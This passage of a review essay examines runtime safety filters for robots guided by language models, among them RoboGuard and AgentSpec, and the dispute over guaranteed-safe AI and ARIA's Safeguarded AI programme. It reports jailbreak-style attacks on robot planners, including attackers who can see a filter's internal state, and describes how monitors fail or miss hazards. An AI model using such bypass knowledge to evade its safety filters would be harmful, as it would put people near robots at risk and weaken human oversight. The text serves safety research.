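Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and entering a hazardous area. They used maps of an office building, a laboratory and an office park, randomly adding and removing objects. Under hostile instructions meant to defeat the planner's own safety training, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans from over 92% to under 3%. The share rose to about 5% when the attacker could see the filter's internal state. In a smaller test on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked every unsafe plan.

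RoboGuard did not block any safe tasks, but there were only ten in each setting. Most were as simple as counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed. If each task is an independent trial, ten successes are compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 26%.

Unsafe plans got through because the rule-writing model had missed a constraint. In some tests, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

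Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 250 hazardous household tasks in simulation. With handwritten rules, the robot completed none of them, but the rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. The result on hazardous tasks is weak evidence that the rules would block new dangers, because the researchers wrote them from the test set's own descriptions of the risks.

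They also showed a language model a tenth of the hazardous tasks, had it write the rules, and tested these rules on the rest. About 96% of the tasks the rules blocked were hazardous, but the rules blocked only about 71% of the hazardous tasks. The paper also describes the 96% as the share of hazardous tasks blocked, which is hard to reconcile with the 71%. Some rules were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering plants. In a separate driving test with eight scenarios, handwritten rules prevented every traffic violation, while rules written by the model succeeded in five scenarios.

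*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that filters the high-level commands of a simulated car. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car would stay safe and could still complete its mission. To do so, the car must pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal before its fuel runs out. Tsai and Hariri deliberately introduced faulty commands and ran 108 drives with each of six designs. The new monitor raised the share of successful missions from 44% to 73%. Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults.

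Those monitors failed because their specification did not cover checkpoints, restricted zones or fuel, so much of the improvement came from a wider specification. The fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane, is also important. In all 30 unsuccessful drives with the new monitor, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, and 24 of those drives also failed on driving safety.

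*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tests whether the checks need to be outside the language model. In 53% of cases, a model directing a group of robots sent commands it should have withheld. Giving it a list of the robots' actual skills reduced this rate to 23%, and describing the checks in its prompt did not lower it further. When separate software enforced the checks, the rate fell to zero, although the sample was small enough that the true rate could be as high as 8%.

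| Test | Without the filter | With the filter | Effect on safe actions | Hazards outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, hostile instructions | Over 92% of plans unsafe | Under 3% | No refusals in ten tasks | No clear case; three general rules covered the harmful behaviours |
| AgentSpec, handwritten rules | 0–79% of hazardous tasks completed, depending on the category | 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | No; the rules came from the test set's risk descriptions |
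| AgentSpec, rules written by a model | Same categories of hazard | About 29% of hazardous tasks missed | Some rules too broad, such as a ban on pouring | New tasks, but from the same categories |
| Tsai and Hariri | 56% of missions failed | 27% | 1–11% of feasible commands rejected | No; the faults were of the kinds the monitor checks |
| *Physical Agentic AI* | 53% of cases with a wrong command | 0% | No false blocks | Eight faults chosen by the researchers, all blocked |

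Tsai and Hariri measured their monitor's rejection rates on drives without faults, and the rates varied with how far ahead the monitor looked. Judging from the fractions they report, they seem to have run only about six such drives per setting, so the rates are rough.

The filters clearly helped with the dangers their designers anticipated. None of these tests measured how a filter performs when the danger depends on a property it has no symbol for, although the wine in the kettle was an accidental example of such a danger.

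### Errors in turning a scene into symbols

Even when a model has the right symbols, the software may attach them to the wrong objects. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) reports tests with a real robot that handles and pours from containers. Most estimates of object positions were accurate enough, but the errors grew when objects were crowded or partly hidden. The software could also confuse containers that looked alike. The system rejects a plan that refers to a missing object, but if the software swapped the names of two bottles, a plan to pour from the wrong one would pass this check because both bottles exist.

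Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, offer a partial remedy. Their perception software produces a set of possible states instead of one best guess. Engineers calibrate it on labelled examples so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. For example, if a kettle might contain either water or wine, the shield blocks the robot from heating it. In a case study of an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, this method lowered the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that assumed perfect perception.

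The 95% figure holds only if future images resemble the calibration images. The list of possible states is also fixed in advance, so if it has no state for "kettle with wine", the set can never include that state. The method can also leave the robot with no permitted action, in which case Scarbro and colleagues suggest handing control to a person.

As with other models, better-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for a missing symbol. Software that perfectly estimates how likely an object is to be a steel drum still provides no information about the solvent. Ma and colleagues add that once a model has dropped a safety-relevant detail, later risk scoring cannot reliably recover it. Learned models can have the same problem because, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, a compressed representation may keep enough information to earn a high average reward but not enough to predict a hazard.

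RoboGuard is also exposed to common-cause failure. The planner and the filter use the same map, and in the tests both ran on the same language model, GPT-4o. If the mapping software misses a person, the planner may send the robot towards them, and the filter will have no rule to prevent it. In one test on the real robot, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraints. It added a rule against collision only after the robot found a person. That was early enough in the test, but if a person stepped out from behind a shelf, the robot would need a separate collision-avoidance system. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate model of the robot's surroundings and that perception needs its own safeguards.

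### Which assumptions are old and which are new

Like the earlier designs, these filters assume that the model includes every relevant danger, that the sensed state is correct and that the fallback is safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the first assumption. Its shield lets a designer leave some quantities unknown, such as how strongly a train responds to its controls, and uses measurements during operation to narrow their possible values. But the designer still has to name each unknown quantity, so a warehouse filter could learn about the contents of drums this way only if someone had included "contents" in its model.

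Like other runtime monitors, these filters assume that the fallback is safe. In an example from AgentSpec, a robot fills a mug with water, carries it to a laptop and is about to pour when the filter stops it. Stopping prevents the damage only if the robot keeps hold of the mug. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) criticises RoboGuard for concentrating on plans before execution, and proposes supervision that continues during the task and can undo steps.

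Turning a scene into symbols adds a new difficulty, because an error in a symbol has no magnitude. A designer who expects distance errors of up to ten centimetres can make the robot brake ten centimetres earlier, but can't add a similar margin between "water" and "solvent". The closest equivalent is a set of possible labels, like the one Scarbro and colleagues use.

Using a language model to write rules is also new. In most earlier designs, people fixed the specification before the machine started and could review it. RoboGuard writes part of its specification during operation, so it can respond to a hammer or a construction area that no designer listed. However, nobody reviews each formula before the robot relies on it.

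*RoboSafe* (2025) has a language model write safety checks from camera images and stored examples. It saves new checks that run without errors, even though they may be wrong, so a mistaken check could stay in memory and influence later decisions. RoboSafe still reduced hazardous actions by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives in simulated household tests.

### What a capable planner can add

The planner may detect dangers that the filter's rules omit. For example, a language model trained on text about warehouses might infer that a steel drum could contain something flammable and ask before moving it next to a heater. In RoboGuard's tests, the planner without a filter refused almost 99% of harmful requests that users made directly, so adding RoboGuard lowered the share of unsafe plans for these requests only from 1.3% to 0.2%.

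HomeGuard provides evidence that training can improve this ability. Lu and colleagues trained models to judge a household task directly from an image, without reducing the scene to a list of symbols. Their data contain about 16,000 scenes, including pairs that differ only in the hazard. For example, one scene might show a metal bowl in a microwave and the other a ceramic bowl. Training improved the models' identification of risks by more than 30% and made them flag fewer safe scenes as dangerous. When the researchers connected HomeGuard to robot planners, the rate of tasks completed safely rose by about 16%.

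The training scenes came from a list of 33 safety principles, so these gains do not show how well the models detect entirely new kinds of danger. However, HomeGuard performed about as well as leading commercial models on outside tests with unfamiliar scenes, which suggests that it had learned more than a fixed list of examples.

However, RoboGuard's tests with hostile instructions showed that a planner's caution is hard to guarantee. A filter that enforces its rules separately is much harder to bypass with such instructions. Designers can combine the two by letting the robot act only when the planner does not refuse and the filter accepts the plan, though this would probably lead to more unnecessary refusals.

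The combination helps less if the planner and the designers miss the same hazards. Suppose a filter stops 80 of 100 hazards, and the planner alone would detect 70. If the planner is equally good at detecting every kind of hazard, it catches 14 of the 20 that the filter misses, and six remain. If it is worse at detecting hazards the designers didn't list, and catches only five of those 20, 15 remain.

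The tests of RoboGuard and AgentSpec used language models from 2024, and newer planners probably detect more hazards. A filter with a fixed list of symbols does not improve in the same way, so the planner may provide a growing share of the protection against unlisted hazards.

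## The dispute over AI safety guarantees based on world models

Action filters for robots check for a few known dangers in a known building. Some AI safety researchers want to check the actions of far more capable AI systems in a similar way, with a mathematical guarantee that the systems will not cause serious harm. Critics doubt that anyone can build a world model good enough to support such a guarantee.

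### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs for AI systems with safety guarantees. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The designs have three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

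Supporters of these guarantees argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A verifier could instead cover every case that the world model contains. As with Simplex, nobody would have to understand how the AI system works internally.

Dalrymple also designed a research programme on this idea for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. His thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), gives an example of a specification. In words, it reads:

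P(the AI's actions harm someone who would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

The world model has to predict what happens both if the AI acts and if it does nothing. If a warehouse robot's model omits the solvent in a drum, it predicts no fire in either case, and the calculated probability of harm is zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret ranks low, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved to be a valid simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still. Designers could combine several levels, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and human society more loosely. At every level, the definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The safety proofs for Simplex, shields and barrier functions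 depend on the same assumption.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a brake fails, but they have no comparable basis for estimating the probability that a particular pedestrian will step into the road. This second kind of uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

Dalrymple and colleagues handle it by giving the model a set of possible behaviours with no probabilities attached. The verifier must then show that the system is safe enough for every behaviour in the set:

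max P(harm | *b*) ≤ *p*, over all *b* in *B*

Here *B* is the set of behaviours and *p* is the highest acceptable risk.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second. It normally stops within 1.2 metres, but one time in 1,000 its brakes work at half strength and it needs 2.2 metres. The model allows a pedestrian to step out 2 metres or more ahead. In the worst case, 2 metres, the robot hits the pedestrian only if its brakes are weak, so the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. The robot would hit a pedestrian who stepped out 1 metre ahead even with good brakes, so if the designer adds that case to the model, the worst-case risk rises to 1 and the verifier rejects that speed.

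With this method, the designer doesn't have to invent probabilities but still has to decide where the set ends. The set also contains only behaviours that the model can represent, so a range of distances for the pedestrian does not cover a loose wheel.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the model itself. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps should stay safe with a probability of at least

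(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With an *ε* of one in a million and ten steps a second, this is about 96% over an hour and 42% over a day. The formula is correct but doesn't provide a way to find *ε*.

The proposal therefore also includes a runtime monitor, which checks for signs that the world model is wrong, as ModelPlex does, and hands control to a backup system if it finds any. For a self-driving car, the backup would have a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. Operators could also approve the AI system for a limited period, after which it would enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. The approval would expire even if the monitor detected nothing, but the next approval may rely on the same wrong model.

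### Proofs about symbols and physical machines

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the most detailed critiques. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Dickson first argues that proofs concern symbols and not the world. NASA had a formal guarantee for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only errors in the program, not the physical process of landing or even a defective transistor in the computer.

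Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model only has to be conservative. A model might include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. If the real temperature stays below that limit, a proof that relies on the limit applies to the real machine. She also gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players.

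Ammann is right that an imprecise model can still support a valid guarantee. But someone has to establish that the temperature really cannot reach 50 degrees, and a proof inside the model cannot do that. The table-tennis robot shows that a simplified model can be useful, which is a weaker property than being conservative. As Ammann notes, nobody has proved a limit on the spring model's error. The robot's designers did not need one, because an error there only loses the robot a point.

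### Biology, society and incomplete data

Dickson's second argument is that science has no adequate rules for the most worrying dangers. He argues that a model would have to simulate a whole human body at the molecular level to predict whether a new virus is harmful. He also does not expect chatbots to come with proofs that they will never misinform anyone.

Ammann largely concedes the point about chatbots. She considers the approach unsuitable for natural language and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She replies that a much simpler model could be enough for viruses. A program could compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus enter a cell. If none would, the virus could not infect a person. Because the check is conservative, it would also block some useful gene therapies.

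Comparing viral proteins with cell proteins is a good example of how to simplify a hard problem, but it can miss a mechanism. Antibodies from an earlier dengue infection can attach to the virus and help it enter certain cells. The comparison does not include this route because the antibody binds to the cell. The check would probably still catch dengue, which can also enter cells without antibodies. For an unfamiliar virus, biologists would need to know that they had listed every route.

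Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors, prefers a narrower guarantee. In a comment on Ammann's post, he proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences and that engineers prove a synthesis machine can make only those. The proof is about the machine, so it requires no model of the human body. It does not cover the board's judgement about which sequences are safe.

Dickson's third argument is that even a perfect set of rules needs data about the current state of the world as initial conditions, and those data are never complete. Ammann replies that complete data are necessary only for exact predictions. A model used only to show that a quantity stays below a limit can start from a range of possible values.

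The Cruise accident supports both of them. A margin of a few centimetres would not have corrected the pedestrian's position in the taxi's software. But a more conservative model could have treated her position after the impact as unknown, which would have required the taxi to stay still.

### Whether the guarantees reach the dangers that matter

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the proposal, and the organisers offered him co-authorship. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. One of his objections is that the weights of a large neural network, the numbers it learns in training, are far too complicated to reason about. Ammann and Omohundro agree, but reply that their proofs would concern the AI's proposed actions, so nobody would need to understand the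 weights.

Hatfield-Dodds raises a harder objection in a comment on Ammann's post. He argues that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility, but point to the dangers of general AI when they explain why it matters. He finds it "risible" to claim that conservative models can be both correct and useful for such problems, and says the proposal is "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it.

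Ammann argues that guarantees in narrow domains would add up, because verified software, power grids and water supplies would leave fewer targets for a hostile AI or a person using one. Omohundro adds that every engineering discipline already handles a complicated world with simplified models. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that give strong assurance that a chip will work. Another commenter considers the label "vaporware" unfair because the paper was less than a year old.

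Chip design is a favourable example, because manufacturers tightly control production and can measure large numbers of chips. Power grids are a better test, and both Ammann and ARIA name them as a suitable use. Engineers understand the physics of grids very well, but North American planning models failed to predict ten large disturbances, often because of software settings inside solar and wind farms. Understanding the science of a domain well therefore does not ensure that a model of a particular system is complete, although grid operators can at least correct their models after each disturbance.

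Hatfield-Dodds also likes the plan for runtime monitoring but thinks monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", and a commenter more sympathetic to the approach also calls the name a misnomer. It is a weaker criticism of the design, because the guarantee depends on a world model that may be wrong, so monitoring still has a purpose.

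### Layered guards as an alternative

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They distinguish between avoiding faults, tolerating faults when they occur, and recovering from failures. They consider avoiding faults infeasible for AI at present because it requires a thorough understanding of how a system works. They prefer layered guards like those used in nuclear power stations.

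They regard building an accurate model of the surroundings as the fundamental problem for both approaches, because their guards need world models too. They expect the problem to become harder with very advanced AI, whose abilities might come from concepts unlike human ones. A guard that uses human concepts might then be unable to represent what the system is doing.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to such doubts. First, like their critics, they recommend several layers of protection, so the two camps differ mainly in how much they would rely on the proof. Second, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, they argue that an AI could carry out complicated harmful plans only in a world predictable enough to model.

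The second reply is the most persuasive. If ispace had written down the most sudden change in ground height its altitude filter could accept, moving the landing site to a crater might have prompted someone to check that limit. But people can review only assumptions that someone has noticed and written down. The third reply is weaker, because an AI might predict the world well without humans having a model they can read and verify. Many accidents, such as the Iberian blackout, also happen without anyone planning them.

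### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis divided the planned work into three areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to build models and verifiable controllers, and applications. He wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing a power grid or managing a supply chain. He hoped this would help persuade countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind such safeguards.

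In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, so a dedicated team would add much less.

In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this work was meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chatbot. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it now considers that assumption false. Existing projects on physical systems will continue to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extending a few of them. Ammann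 replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, attributes the overall change to faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. AI is making cyberattacks easier, and an earlier US programme had shown that formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. Such proofs used to take too much work for large systems, but AI could reduce that work.

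ARIA does not give infeasibility as a reason for any of these changes, and in 2025 it said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged". Under the new thesis, ARIA still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. One possible product is a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup, which is the standard design for runtime assurance. The thesis also includes runtime checks that observations are consistent with the model of the environment, as an additional layer of defence.

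The change does affect how soon evidence will arrive. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration, and the cancelled call might have produced one on a physical system. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would settle less of the dispute, because a program's code is already a precise text that a verifier can analyse. Even in cybersecurity, a model can leave out a danger. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In a "Rowhammer" attack, for example, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A software proof that assumes reliable memory does not cover this.

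### Whether AI can find what a model leaves out

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) forecasts that AI will make formal verification a normal part of software engineering. The mathematical side of that forecast looks sound. Ammann reported in early 2025 that AI's success rate on a standard set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI has advanced much further since. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but had doubts about the earlier steps of writing the model and the specification.

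Ammann expects AI to help with those steps as well, by suggesting parts of a model and producing surprising examples that expose its gaps. Her main evidence is the success of AI programming assistants. Her 2026 thesis cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But that software already existed, and a designer looking for what a world model omits has no finished version to compare it with.

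The AgentSpec experiment, in which a language model wrote a robot's safety rules, provides some more direct evidence. The rules missed many hazardous tasks, even though those tasks came from the same categories as the model's examples. The experiment did not test whether AI can discover a new kind of danger.

AI is most likely to help when someone has already recorded the missing mechanism. The limit on repeated voltage dips that contributed to the South Australian blackout was in the wind turbines' software, and the cliff that led to Hakuto-R's navigation error was part of the Moon's known terrain. An AI that compared every manual, settings file and map with the model might have found both. Other mechanisms are known to people but not written down. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build its models of them. If nobody has observed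 a mechanism, someone has to run experiments or wait for an anomaly to reveal it.

Making models easier to build also creates new risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from large collections of rules. Each rule could be reasonable by itself while the collection was contradictory or incomplete. In ordinary logic, contradictory assumptions can prove any statement, including that a dangerous action is safe. Software can search for contradictions, but this may not reveal missing rules, because an incomplete set can still be consistent.

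Common-cause failure is another risk. In Dalrymple's 2024 design, the AI systems that write the world model, search for proofs and control the plant all start from general pretrained models, possibly the same one. A simple proof checker would catch a false proof from any of them, but it would not detect a danger that all of them had overlooked. Ammann therefore wants human experts to keep writing the models, with AI's help, and to be able to audit everything. She acknowledges in her thesis that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. She lists how much AI can help as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

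Researchers could measure this ability directly by giving an AI the design documents for a system that later failed and asking what the model of that system leaves out. The failure would have to be too recent to be in the AI's training data. They would also have to count false leads as well as correct answers, because a list of 10,000 possible omissions would be little help to an engineer. Neither Ammann nor ARIA reports such a test.

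ARIA's cybersecurity work may provide something similar. On the funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will then attack each system. If the attackers break a proven property and the proof is correct, one of its assumptions must be false. Comparing these false assumptions with the ones that AI had flagged in advance would show how often AI finds them.
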